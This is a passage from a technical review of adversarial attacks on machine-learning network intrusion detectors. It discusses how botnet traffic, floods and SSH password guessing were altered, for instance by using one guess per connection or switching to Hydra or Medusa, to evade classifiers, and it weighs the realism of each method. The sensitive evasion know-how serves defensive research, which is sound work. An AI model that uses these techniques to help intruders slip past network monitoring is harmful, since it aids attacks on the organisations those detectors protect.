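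The trojan kept contacting its server and receiving orders throughout, but much less often. The original made 75 to 100 flows every five minutes, while the best altered versions averaged just over five, or about one a minute. Rigaki and Garcia consider that rate acceptable for someone who controls many infected machines. It might be too slow for an intruder copying out large files.

The blocker rejected everything unlike a single profile, which made evasion harder. But the attackers had an easier task in other respects, because they knew which profile to imitate and trained on the same chat recordings that defined it. They adjusted size, duration and timing, which are close to the three properties the blocker measured, and they knew that it made a decision every five minutes. The trojan sent ordinary web requests to a server that didn't belong to Facebook, so a check of addresses or content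 could have exposed it.

*Evading a Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection System through Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested the same blocker, Stratosphere, using a different search method. It reports that botnet flows with edited properties also evaded the blocker, so the weakness doesn't seem to depend on one generator.

A command channel is easier for an attacker to alter because the attacker runs both the malware and the server it talks to, and so can change the replies as well. Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues (2025) use this advantage in *DeepRed*. They query a detector to build a substitute for it, search for useful changes in feature space, and then reproduce those changes in real command-and-control operations by padding messages and adding packets. The features they consider include the number of packets and bytes coming back from the other side.

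The operations in *DeepRed* include running commands on a remote machine and copying out data, and the attack must still work. *DeepRed* targets five detectors and assumes an attacker who knows neither the detectors' features nor their training data.

Live attacks also have to be fast. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) argue that many evasion methods need too much computation to be practical in real settings. They train an agent in advance against a surrogate model, so it can later alter traffic without a new search for each flow.

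### Floods

Floods tolerate less change than command channels, which can slow down and remain useful. In 2019, Aiken and Scott-Hayward tested altered floods against Neptune, a detector for software-defined networks, where a central controller can access data from the whole network. They used SYN floods, which send connection requests faster than a server can clear them. Changing a few features reduced detection from 100% to 0% for several classifiers.

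Detection rates can't show whether the altered flood could still exhaust a server. A convincing test would compare how many legitimate visitors the server turned away during the original flood and during the altered one.

Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2024) also studied attacks on the traffic itself in *Towards realistic problem-space adversarial attacks against machine learning in network intrusion detection*. In a follow-up, *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) applied one feature-space and one problem-space attack to normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled testbed. They concluded that protection against problem-space attacks needs more foundational research. In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) advise extreme caution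 about any conclusions about robustness drawn from feature-space attacks.

### Do researchers check that the attack still works?

A survey by He et al. found that researchers who alter traffic have generally not checked whether it remains malicious. In 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy repeated this finding. Mutua and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier work.

The finding is a fair generalization, and Simidžioski's thesis is an example of it, but there were exceptions well before 2026. In 2018, Homoliak and colleagues obtained working remote shells, and Rigaki and Garcia confirmed that their trojan still received commands. In 2021, Han and colleagues checked the effect of two replayed attacks.

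Researchers have rarely checked in the same run whether an altered attack evades detection and still works, and this narrower claim is easier to defend. Homoliak and colleagues came close. They classified traffic from attacks that had succeeded, but no detector was running that could have interrupted those attacks. Rigaki and Garcia tested both at once, with one trojan and one blocker.

The table compares the main studies with the five conditions for a working evasion.

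| Study | Model mislabels the features | Traffic produces the features | Session survives | Attack reaches its goal | Whole system misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutua and colleagues | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Ennaji and colleagues | For some attacks | In edited recordings | Not shown | Not shown | Some added timing checks caught it |
| Simidžioski | Yes | In edited recordings | Partly, by replay | Not shown | Not shown |
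| Han and colleagues | Yes | In edited recordings | Partly, by replay | For two of six attacks | Not shown |
| Aiken and Scott-Hayward | Yes | Unclear | Not needed for a SYN flood | Unclear | Unclear |
| Homoliak and colleagues | Yes | Yes, live | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Hajizadeh and colleagues | Yes, in feature space | Yes, live | Yes | A design requirement | Unclear |
| Rigaki and Garcia | Yes | Yes, live | Yes | Yes, orders still arrived | One live blocker only |

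## Can an attacker evade a detector by running the same attack differently?

Rigaki and Garcia rewrote their trojan to change its traffic. An intruder can often do this with much less work by choosing different options in an attack tool or using another tool that does the same job. Verkerken and colleagues argue that real attackers would try this before calculating changes to packets or features. Verkerken's team changed one option of a password-guessing tool and repeated the attack against models that had caught at least 99% of the original attack. In 17 of 25 tests, the models detected less than 0.1% of the new attack's connections.

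### Changing the actions instead of the data

Verkerken and colleagues call such a change a host-space perturbation. The attacker reaches the same goal from the same hosts under their control, but with a different set of operations than they would normally use. For instance, an intruder who wants to know which ports are open might scan more slowly, or probe each port by hand with a simpler program. A broadly defined goal, such as "scan these ports", allows more alternatives than a narrow one, such as "scan these ports slowly with this tool".

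The definition's threat model assumes that the attacker wants to reach G without being detected and expects the detector to catch the usual method. The attacker may act only on machines they already control, using privileges they already have. This rules out running commands that need administrator rights the attacker lacks, or bribing an employee for a password.

According to Verkerken and colleagues, host-space perturbations meet the requirements that Pierazzi and colleagues set for problem-space attacks, but they don't apply a transformation T to existing traffic z. Instead, the attacker runs O′, the network produces new traffic z′, and the extractor computes φ(z′). Because z′ is working traffic between two real machines, it avoids a common problem with feature-space attacks, which start from a misclassified vector that real traffic may not be able to produce. It is uncertain whether the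 model will misclassify z′, and the definition of a host-space perturbation doesn't require it to.

### Had anyone tried this before?

Verkerken and colleagues looked for studies in which an attacker evaded a detector by acting differently on a controlled machine, and found none among 201 papers. They started from six well-known works and collected 316 papers that those works had reviewed or that cited them. A keyword search narrowed these to the 201 with an adversarial evaluation, which two researchers then examined. Only 12 of the 201 studies had collected original network data. The closest case was the 2024 study by Catillo and colleagues, which used the attacking machine's network settings to delay traffic. It would qualify if the attacker had administrator rights.

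The review's count of zero is too low for the field as a whole. Verkerken and colleagues themselves give the example of an infected machine that contacts its controller at different intervals, and Rigaki and Garcia's trojan did that in 2018. Homoliak and colleagues also ran real exploits over deliberately disturbed connections. The review acknowledges that its selection may have missed some work, but its count is still good evidence that such tests are rare.

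### One guess per connection, or several

CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 both contain password guessing against an SSH remote-login server. The tool that produced this traffic tried several passwords on each connection before the server closed it. Changing one option makthe tool open a new connection for every guess. An attacker needs no extra privileges to do this, and the server still checks every guess.

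Neither dataset includes the single-guess version, and outside researchers can't run new attacks on the networks the data came from. Verkerken and colleagues therefore produced the missing traffic with a generator they had built, which runs attack and server software in an isolated network and labels the resulting flows. They configured the attacking machine and the server to match the original datasets' documentation. *ConCap* (2025) describes the generator and reports that its flows are equivalent, for detection, to those from other environments.

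They also ran both versions of the attack between two laptops on a home network with more than 35 active devices, including games consoles and smart light bulbs. They trained one set of models on the multi-guess version and another on the single-guess version, then tested each set on the other version.

Each test used the same five kinds of classifier, including a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, and boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. All detected at least 99.3% of the version they were trained on, with false positive rates below 0.1%. The table shows how much of the other version they detected.

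| Classifier | 2017 data, trained on this attack only | 2017 data, trained on all attacks | 2018 data | Home network, trained on multi-guess | Home network, trained on single-guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
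| Deep neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The boosted trees detected 98.6% of the single-guess flows when password guessing was the only attack in their training data, but almost none after training on every attack in the 2017 dataset. Verkerken and colleagues see this as a drawback of covering more kinds of attack. Presumably the rule the trees learned from password guessing alone happened to cover both versions of the attack, and adding other attacks led them to learn a different rule.

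On the home network, the support vector machine and the neural network detected the multi-guess version perfectly after training on single guesses, but did badly at detecting single guesses after training on the multi-guess version. Whether a version evades detection depends on which one the model was trained on and the decision boundary it learned, so neither is inherently stealthy.

When the detection rate is zero, the number of flows an attack needs to succeed doesn't matter. The model would flag none of them, whether the intruder opened 200 connections or 2,000.

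In the benchmark tests, the generator might have caused some of the missed detections, because its traffic came from a different network. *Towards Secure and Generalizable Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Verkerken, 2025), an earlier dissertation on the same experiments, reports a control in which the original multi-guess attack was re-created in the generator. Detectors caught between 86% and 99.9% of that attack in nine of ten cases, so the generator explains only a small part of most of the drops. The exception was the random forest trained on 2018 data, which caught only 43% of the re-created attack, so its 0% on the single-guess version is weaker evidence of the option's effect. The home-network results don't have this problem, because both versions came from the same two laptops.

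### Other tools, poor connections and a different operating system

An attacker can also switch to another password-guessing tool. Verkerken and colleagues tested two, Hydra and Medusa, against the models they trained on the multi-guess attack. They also repeated the original attack over degraded connections and from a newer version of the attacker's operating system. Each cell below gives the detection rate for the model trained on 2017 data, then the rate for the model trained on 2018 data. The first column of results is the control from the dissertation.

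| Classifier | Original attack, re-created | Hydra | Medusa | Degraded connection | Newer operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 89% / 86% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 74% / 73% | 75% / 75% |
| Random forest | 99.9% / 43% | 2% / 0% | 66% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 85% / 0% |
| Boosted trees | 89% / 86% | 2% / 0% | under 1% / 0% | 88% / 73% | 96% / 75% |
| Support vector machine | 90% / 91% | 89% / 90% | 21% / 33% | 75% / 73% | 75% / 75% |
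| Deep neural network | 91% / 91% | 94% / 90% | 22% / 88% | 82% / 75% | 77% / 75% |

Hydra evaded the three tree-based models almost completely but hardly affected the other two. Medusa evaded most models, though the neural network trained on 2018 data still caught 88% of its flows. An attacker who couldn't observe the detector would have trouble predicting which tool would evade it.

The changes that are hardest for an attacker to make did the least to evade detection. Degrading the connection requires administrator rights, and replacing the operating system might require physical access to the machine. The re-created attack is a fairer baseline than the datasets' own recordings, which Verkerken and colleagues use. Detection rates on those recordings exceed 99.9%, so the comparison makes the changes look moderately effective. Compared with the re-created attack, degrading the connection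 lowered the boosted trees' detection rate by about one percentage point on the 2017 data, and the newer operating system did not lower it.

Homoliak and colleagues had found a much larger effect from similar disturbances, perhaps because their classifiers relied more on the quality of the connection.

Some changes had no effect at all. Running more guesses in parallel against a single server left the flows and the detection rates unchanged.

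In an appendix, Verkerken and colleagues try other attacks against models trained on the 2017 data:

- **Slowloris.** Detection fell from at least 99.9% to zero for all five classifiers. But some variants opened fewer connections or waited longer between packets, and either change could leave the server able to answer ordinary visitors. The paper gives detection rates, not the effect on the server.
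- **Web fuzzing.** Detection fell from between 95% and 100% to 20% for the tree-based models and zero for the other two. The baseline rests on little data. Zaro counts only 104 distinct web-attack flows in a corrected version of this dataset, so a test on a fifth of them would contain about 21.
- **Port scans.** Detection fell from over 99% to between 57% and 71%. Several of the variants closely resembled the original scan.

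A further test used a dataset from a network of smart devices. Models trained on its recordings of Slowloris all missed the researchers' version of the attack, and four of five missed their version of Hydra. For this dataset, the researchers couldn't find out which commands had produced the original recordings, so they couldn't re-create the original attacks as a control. Some of the drop in detection may therefore come from differences between the networks.

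More complex models did no better on the single-guess attack. An autoencoder, a recurrent neural network and ChatGPT 5.4, which received example flows in its prompt, each detected about 99% or more of the multi-guess attack and none of the single-guess version. The autoencoder's result is surprising because anomaly detectors are supposed to flag unfamiliar traffic. If it was trained only on benign flows, as Kitsune's autoencoders are, the single-guess connections must have resembled ordinary traffic as well as differing from the known attack. However, the researchers say they developed all three models from both benign and attack flows, so it's unclear whether the autoencoder worked purely as an anomaly detector.

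### Why one option changes so much

In every SSH connection, the two machines open a TCP connection, announce their software versions and agree on encryption keys before the attacker can send a guess. In the single-guess version, the attacker closes the connection after one failure. In the multi-guess version, the attacker keeps guessing until the server closes the connection, which a standard OpenSSH server does after six failures.

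It would be natural to expect six times as many packets from six guesses, but the opening and closing steps happen only once. If those steps take *a* packets and each guess takes *b*, a connection with *k* guesses has *a + bk* packets. Going from one guess to six multiplies the total by

(a + 6b) / (a + b),

which equals six only if *a* is zero. On the home network, multi-guess connections had about 60% more outgoing packets than single-guess ones. If they all carried six guesses, a ratio of 1.6 means that opening and closing a connection took about as many outgoing packets as seven guesses.

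Verkerken and colleagues found that other features changed by very different amounts. A multi-guess connection lasted about five times as long as a single-guess one and had 155% more incoming packets, but its average data rate was roughly 70% lower. It also had about 85% fewer retransmissions, which nobody could have predicted from the number of guesses. In a two-dimensional plot of the flows, the two versions form separate clusters, with the re-created multi-guess flows close to those in the 2017 dataset. A model trained on one cluster won't necessarily classify the other as malicious.

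An attacker can't edit the server's replies but can change how many arrive in each connection. The server has to answer every guess, so an attacker who puts fewer guesses in each connection also gets fewer replies in each. This matters because many studies assume that an attacker can't change these incoming packets. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* describes some features of the replies as extremely difficult to access, and Zaro holds the replies fixed.

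The test behind Zaro's main robustness scores also limits the change in a typical feature to roughly a doubling, but the password-guessing option changes the duration about fivefold. A detector could therefore do well in that test and still miss the single-guess attack.

Making only one guess per connection adds little time to the attack. Judging by the measured durations, six such connections, made one after another, would take about 16% longer than one connection with six guesses. They would also involve nearly four times as many outgoing packets.

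Those extra connections could expose the attack in other ways. The server still logs every failed login, and a simple rule that counts connections from one machine would trigger sooner. Verkerken and colleagues tested models that classify each flow separately, so their results don't show whether the defender's whole system would miss the attack.

### Imitating the change by editing features

Verkerken and colleagues used the home-network data to test whether researchers could edit old flow records instead of running the new attack. They multiplied the packet and byte counts in the single-guess flows by six and divided those in the multi-guess flows by six, then recalculated the features that depend on these counts to keep the records consistent. They then gave each edited set to the models trained on the version it was meant to represent.

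Those models detected essentially all of the real flows of that version, so they should also have detected edited records that imitated it well. The support vector machine and the neural network did, but the three tree-based models detected none of the edited records. A researcher who relied on those records would have wrongly reported that the attack completely evaded three detectors.

The records were wrong because the guess about the attack's traffic was wrong. They were still arithmetically consistent, so checks like those of Grini and colleagues or Zaro can't detect the error. A more careful estimate, with a fixed number of packets for opening each connection, might have been more accurate. But the researcher would still have to predict delays and retransmissions, and Verkerken and colleagues point out that anyone who has measured these already has the real traffic.

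They consider editing the packet capture no more practical for this attack. Splitting a connection that contains several guesses into connections with one guess each would require inventing a new opening and key exchange for each guess, along with plausible server replies. Some edited captures can be replayed from the attacker's machine, which would count as a host-space perturbation if the attacker had the necessary privileges. They argue that the test should then use the packets the router records, not the edited file.

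*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* defends constrained feature edits as an established way to approximate realistic evasion without carrying out the attack. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) calls attacks on normalized features a standard protocol and argues that an attacker could plausibly make the small changes it tests. Both acknowledge that some altered records may have no matching traffic. The password-guessing experiment also suggests that tests limited to small changes may miss the changes an attacker would find easiest to make.

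*Categorical Robustness Assessment* also argues that a model able to withstand a white-box attack must withstand weaker black-box attacks. This is true only if both attackers are limited to the same changes and the white-box search finds an evasion whenever one exists. An attacker who knows nothing about the model but can alter a flow's duration fivefold may succeed even if a fully informed attacker limited to small changes fails.

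### Training on the variant

Defenders can train on a variant once they know about it. When Verkerken and colleagues added 80% of a variant's flows to the training data, detection of the remaining 20% rose above 99.9%, and detection of the original attack did not fall. Defenders may not need to record the variant on their own network. Verkerken and colleagues also added generated flows to the home-network models' training data, and these models then detected 98.8% to 100% of the corresponding real flows.

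This repairs the known gap, but the test flows came from the same tool running in the same way, so the result doesn't show that training on single guesses would help against Medusa or another tool. Verkerken and colleagues accept that one round of retraining can't cover every variant, and suggest grouping commands that produce similar features so that one can represent the rest. They also warn that training a model on many variants of one attack might make it worse at detecting other attacks, which they leave for future work.

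### Evasion, or a failure to generalize?

The experiment has little in common with FGSM, because the researchers did not compute a gradient, keep the change small or query the detector. A sceptic could say they showed only that models trained on one kind of traffic generalized badly to another, a problem machine learning had long before anyone studied adversarial examples.

Verkerken and colleagues expect the objection that these are not adversarial perturbations, and reply that this is an opinion. They argue that in security research the term has come to include changes to a real object, such as malware source code or a phishing page, and that these changes may be small in the object but large in the feature vector. They accept that their models failed because the new flows were out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data, but an attacker doesn't care why the model failed. They consider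 the change adversarial because the attacker expects a detector and acts differently as a result.

This makes the label "adversarial example" depend on the attacker's motive. Suppose two intruders both guess one password per connection, one to avoid detection and the other out of habit. They send the same kind of traffic and the model misses both, but only the first has produced an adversarial example. The first attack can therefore be described as both a failure of the model to generalize and evasion, because the intruder uses that weakness to avoid detection.

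The difference still matters when researchers interpret a robustness score. Zaro measured robustness and generalization on the same models, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%. For the generalization test, Zaro removed one family of attacks from the training data and measured how well the models detected it. On the corrected 2017 data, the averages over six families were:

| Model | Known attacks with small feature changes | Attack families missing from training |
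|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| Boosted trees | 99.4% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 84.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 88.4% | 22.8% |

The random forest and the boosted trees were almost equally robust to small changes, but one caught nearly twice the share of unseen attacks that the other did. Zaro had planned to use altered known attacks as a substitute for new ones, but abandoned the plan after these results.

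Neither of Zaro's two tests covers the single-guess attack. It belongs to a known family, so removing whole families from training wouldn't reproduce it, and its features lie outside the limits of the small-change test. Yet models can miss such a variant as often as they miss an unfamiliar attack. When Zaro removed password guessing from the 2017 training data, the random forest detected 57% of it at test time, and the other three models each detected under 5%. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) separate deliberate changes from the drift of traffic away from old training data, and ask whether the two together do more damage or less.

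How widely the result applies depends partly on how narrowly the models were trained. Most of the password-guessing tests used models trained on only one version of one attack, so a failure on another version is less surprising. On the 2018 data, Zaro's tree-based models caught all the password guessing after training on five other attack families and no password guessing. Broader training might therefore have helped the models of Verkerken and colleagues on that dataset, although Zaro tested the recorded attack and not the single-guess version. On the 2017 data, training on every available attack didn't help, and three of the five models still caught almost nothing.

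Whether a detector misses an attack may also depend on its threshold. Zaro's boosted trees flagged only 10% of unseen port scans, yet a randomly chosen scan flow scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one about 95% of the time. The scores separated most scans from typical benign traffic, but not from the most unusual benign traffic. Verkerken and colleagues report detection at false positive rates below 0.1%, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the missed guesses while raising more false alarms.

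The paper's 125 models cover only five kinds of classifier, each trained on five datasets and repeated five times, and all of them use flow features. Verkerken and colleagues expect that a detector based on the graph of which machines contact each other might not be affected by the password-guessing option, because the same two machines would still be communicating. To evade such a detector, an attacker would have to change something else, for instance by triggering connections with other machines.

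## What must the attacker know about the detector?

An intruder who makes one password guess per connection only needs to suspect that the detector learned from connections with several guesses, as in the experiment by Verkerken and colleagues. Most other methods require more knowledge of the detector. FGSM uses the model's gradient, *PLAA* uses the detector's output, and the traffic-rewriting method of Han and colleagues works best with a list of the detector's features. How realistic such an attack is depends partly on whether an intruder could obtain this information.

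### Five things an attacker might know or control

*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside a network and wants to stay there unnoticed. It lists five things that could help the attacker do this.

| Element | What the attacker might have | How realistic it is |
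|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access, or the ability to read or change it | Any reliable access is unlikely |
| Features | Knowledge of none, some or all of them | Knowing some is likely, knowing all is not |
| Model | No, partial or full knowledge of its settings | Any knowledge is unlikely |
| Feedback | No answers from the detector, a few, or unlimited answers | A few at best, unless the attacker can buy the same product |
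| Depth of alteration | Control over traffic or over the feature vector | Traffic only, unless the attacker controls the detector |

An attacker's access to training data depends on who built the detector. An organization that trains its own model stores the data on its premises, usually on a restricted machine that an intruder might conceivably reach. A vendor keeps its data outside the customer's network, so the intruder would have to break into the vendor as well. Anyone who did so could prepare attacks against every customer using the product.

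An intruder who controlled the detector would have little use for adversarial examples, because there are simpler ways to disable it. elShehaby and Matrawy make a similar argument about an intruder who can see the detector's output. That intruder could try changes until one worked, without computing any gradients, so they argue that this is no longer a machine-learning problem. This is fair for someone who has taken over the running system, but it doesn't cover an insider who leaks a copy of the model, because the recipient could compute gradients on the copy without any access to the running detector.

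The detector's features are the easiest thing for an attacker to guess. *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks* (Debicha, 2023) points out that attackers can read the documentation of common flow-recording programs, such as CICFlowMeter, and research papers that list the features of published detectors. Most of these sources list durations, packet counts and byte counts. Stealing the training data might reveal little more about the features, because an organization may store raw packets and compute the features only when it trains the model.

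elShehaby and Matrawy reply that a guess may be wrong, and that an attack using detailed knowledge of the features no longer counts as black-box. How much the knowledge helps seems more important than the label. Han and colleagues still reached evasion rates of 33% to 84% against Kitsune when the attacker knew none of its features.

The attack that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic alters traffic, relies on partial knowledge of the features, and uses neither feedback nor training data. Few of the studies they reviewed, which go up to March 2021, fit this description. Many gave the attacker full knowledge of the model or unlimited queries, and only a handful altered traffic. Aiken and Scott-Hayward's study of altered floods does fit. Apruzzese and colleagues say detection in that study fell from 99.9% to 70%, although Aiken and Scott-Hayward report that it fell to zero for several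 classifiers.

### Why an outsider seldom sees a verdict

Query-based black-box attacks work against an online image classifier, which returns a label to whoever submits a picture. A network detector sends its alerts to an administrator instead. An intruder whose altered connection stays open can't tell whether the detector missed it or raised an alert that nobody has read yet.

Apruzzese and colleagues identify three situations in which an attacker could see more. One, which they consider unlikely, is that the attacker breaks into the detector's logs or console.

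If a detector blocks traffic automatically, the attacker can check which connections reach an outside machine under their control. Each attempt shows only whether the connection got through, and a failure might be due to a firewall rule or an ordinary network fault. The blocker that Rigaki and Garcia tested made a decision every five minutes, so an attacker who sent several different flows in that time wouldn't know which one had caused the block.

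The attacker can also buy the same commercial product and test it in private, with unlimited queries and nobody watching. But the attacker has to find out which product the target uses, pay for it, and imitate the target's network and settings. Apruzzese and colleagues think only skilled and highly motivated attackers would go to this trouble.

They compare this with a phishing filter that Google built into its Chrome browser. Anyone could test a web page by opening it, and researchers used this to work out how the filter classified pages. They then disguised a phishing page so that its phishing score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. A network detector normally runs on a protected machine, where outsiders can't test it this way.

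Queries against a live detector are also risky because each one sends suspicious traffic. Suppose each query has an independent 1% chance of prompting an investigation. An attacker who needs 50 queries would finish unnoticed about 61% of the time, and one who needs 500 less than 1% of the time. Spreading the queries over weeks might make each one less conspicuous, but it gives the defender longer to find the infected machine. Apruzzese and colleagues consider a few dozen queries plausible, citing a 2019 attack on botnet detectors by Wu and colleagues that needed about that many and evaded detection almost 80% of the time.

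### An attack tree

elShehaby and Matrawy arrange the requirements for evasion in an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the prerequisites below it. At some branching points any one prerequisite is enough, and at others the attacker needs all of them.

elShehaby and Matrawy divide attacks into two main branches. The first covers changes to the feature vector, which require access that an outsider doesn't have, so they judge the whole branch highly impractical. The second covers changes to packets, which an intruder can make. The intruder must keep the connection working and the attack harmful, and must manage the side effects on other features. Finding packets that produce the desired features also requires some knowledge of the features and the model.

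The tree shows how one missing prerequisite can block a route, but its question marks record the researchers' judgement rather than measured probabilities. The researchers marked the preservation of malicious behaviour as uncertain because earlier studies had seldom tested it, not because attacks had failed such tests. An intruder who switches tools also avoids having to work back from features to packets.

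elShehaby and Matrawy then searched the literature from 2022 onwards for attacks that might work without inside knowledge. They discuss three, which rely on blind changes, a surrogate model and side signals. They put the word "practical" in quotation marks for all three, because each has a catch.

### Blind changes

The least demanding method is to alter the traffic without knowing anything about the detector. In a 2024 study, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested this on packets recorded over several years in an organization with more than 300 machines. They added between 1 and 100 bytes of random padding to some of the malicious packets and compared how detectors classified the altered and original versions. They tested 48 detectors in two case studies, one lasting 8 days and the other 4 years.

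The study used long recordings because of concept drift, the gradual change in traffic that makes a model trained on old data less accurate. An attacker can't tell whether a detector has already weakened in this way. The attacker's changes lowered the detection rate under drift, but some backfired.

A weakened detector already misses some attacks, and altering those attacks may expose them. Suppose it flags 600 of 1,000 malicious flows. Padding the flows hides 150 of the 600 but exposes 50 of the 400 it had missed, so the detection rate falls from 60% to 50%. The evasion rate is 25%, because it counts only the 150 hidden flows out of the 600 originally flagged and leaves out the 50 that padding exposed. An intruder whose only compromised machine had gone unnoticed would have been better off leaving its traffic unchanged.

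elShehaby and Matrawy add that the effect varies widely between types of model and that some changes make no statistically significant difference. Blind changes can also be very effective. Homoliak and colleagues didn't tune their network disturbances to any detector, yet one classifier's detection rate fell from 83% to 16%. The attacker's difficulty is that they can't predict which result they will get, and without feedback they can't find out afterwards either.

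Random padding is safest for a botnet's operator, who controls the software at both ends. Another organization's server might reject it.

### A surrogate trained on similar traffic

An attacker can avoid querying the detector by training a surrogate model and searching for traffic changes that fool the surrogate. Debicha, Cochez and colleagues (2023) tried this with botnet traffic in *Adv-Bot*. In their scenario, an infected machine inside a company exchanges messages with a controller outside it. Because the attacker runs both ends, they can change the duration, packet count and byte count in both directions. The attacker tries to make the flows look benign to the surrogate, hoping that the company's detector will make the same mistake.

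In Debicha, the researchers took botnet and benign flows from CTU-13 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and split each dataset into two halves with the same mix of traffic, each half containing more than 32,000 records. The defender trained the detector on three quarters of one half, and the attacker trained the surrogate on three quarters of the other. Malicious and benign flows were equally common in both.

elShehaby and Matrawy object that this gives the attacker 50% of the target's training data. That isn't quite accurate, because the two halves are separate and the attacker never receives the defender's records. The attacker does receive records from the same network, containing the same botnets in the same proportions. A surrogate trained on them will probably learn much the same boundary as the detector.

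Debicha suggests that an attacker could collect such data by recording traffic on the infected machine. But in this scenario the attacker can see only the traffic that passes through that machine, and that traffic is probably much less varied than half of a dataset recorded across a whole network.

elShehaby and Matrawy also doubt that an attacker could obtain labelled data. This objection is weaker, since attackers know which flows their own malware sent and can treat most of the rest as benign. They are less likely to know which other malware the defender used as training examples.

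The 2026 follow-up by Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues kept the half-and-half design, so its average detection rates of 49% to 64% are best read as results for an attacker with unusually good data. A harder test would train the surrogate on one dataset and the detector on the other. The data prepared for *Adv-Bot* would have allowed this, because the researchers kept only features that both datasets share.

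### How well do examples transfer between models?

A surrogate is useful only if the examples that fool it also fool the real detector. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) measured this with about 6.3 million flow records from several datasets. Alatawi ran eight attack algorithms against one neural network and tested the resulting examples on fifteen detectors, including that network.

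The average detection rate for attacks fell from 87% to 67%. This understates the effect, because the second figure covers a mixture of 230,879 unaltered attack records and 205,224 altered ones. If the detectors still caught 87% of the unaltered records, they must have caught about 44% of the altered ones:

(0.67 × 436,103 − 0.87 × 230,879) / 205,224 ≈ 0.44.

That agrees with the average success rate of 56% in the body of the paper, although the abstract gives 41%. The success rate also includes attacks that a detector would have missed anyway. On average, detectors missed 13% of the unaltered records. The last column of this table shows the same calculation for individual detectors.

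| Detector | Unaltered attacks detected | Altered attacks detected (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself, a neural network | 92% | 18% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 97% | 48% |
| Another neural network | 91% | 68% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 98% | 75% |

A detector's similarity to the surrogate did not reliably predict whether the examples would fool it. The second neural network caught about two thirds of them, while the random forest, a different kind of model, caught fewer than a third. The two boosted-tree programs also differed considerably in how many they caught. Part of LightGBM's advantage may come from a lower threshold for raising alarms, since its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 6% of benign flows.

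The choice of attack algorithm made at least as much difference. FGSM, DeepFool and projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative version of FGSM, had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors. JSMA and the version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that limits the largest single change had the lowest rates. An attacker who couldn't test the real detector would have to choose an algorithm without knowing how well its examples would transfer.

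Alatawi also gave the attacker an advantage that an outsider would lack by training the surrogate and the detectors on the same records. *Adv-Bot* at least trained them on different halves of its data. Alatawi altered normalized feature values, not traffic, and so describes the study as a test of feature-level robustness, not of attacks that someone could carry out with packets.

### Inferring the detector's reactions from side signals

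*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attacker who never sees the detector's verdicts. The attacker makes small random changes to traffic and watches five signals: response time, processor use, memory use, packet loss and processing delay. Cryptographers have long known that a device's timing or power consumption can reveal secrets, and the paper applies this idea to intrusion detectors.

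Change-point detection, a statistical method, finds when one of these signals shifts. A regression and a causality test then look for traffic features that might explain the shift. This procedure picked out four features: a flow's duration, packet count, packets per second and bytes per second. The attack then altered these features in small steps.

The target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Its accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%, and its detection rate from 97% to 44%. An additional anomaly detector caught only 16% of the altered traffic.

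The fall in accuracy exaggerates what an attacker could do. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, dropped from 97% to 48%. If only the malicious flows had changed, the number of false alarms would have stayed the same, and precision would have fallen only to about 94%. The researchers seem to have altered benign flows too, and their published procedure applies the changes to every sample. An intruder can't alter everybody else's traffic, so the detection rate of 44% is the more relevant result.

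Even that figure comes from an attack that adds amounts to computed features such as bytes per second. elShehaby and Matrawy classify it as a problem-space attack, but it doesn't derive the new values from altered packets or keep a flow's byte rate consistent with its duration.

An outsider also probably couldn't observe the signals. A detector that receives copies of packets doesn't delay the originals, so an outsider can't learn about the detector's work from the server's response time. If the detector drops some of its copies, the original packets still arrive. Reading its processor or memory use would normally require access to the machine it runs on, and Ennaji and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would get that access. An outsider could learn more about a detector placed directly in the path of the traffic, because any delay it caused would affect the connection itself.

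Even perfect measurements might not show what makes the model flag traffic as suspicious. Any machine that processes traffic does more work when more packets arrive per second, whether or not it contains a model. A random forest does roughly the same amount of work whether it labels a flow benign or malicious. Three of the four features that the method selected measure the amount or rate of traffic, so the attacker may have found features that increase the detector's workload rather than features that trigger an alert. Those features are important to many detectors anyway, and an attacker could have guessed them from the documentation.

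Some of the statistical evidence is also weak. The paper treats a p-value of 0.24 as a sign that the packet rate affects processor use, although its own significance threshold is 0.05. The test of stealth is weak too, because the anomaly detector learned from a mixture of benign and altered traffic, while methods of this type work by isolating rare inputs.

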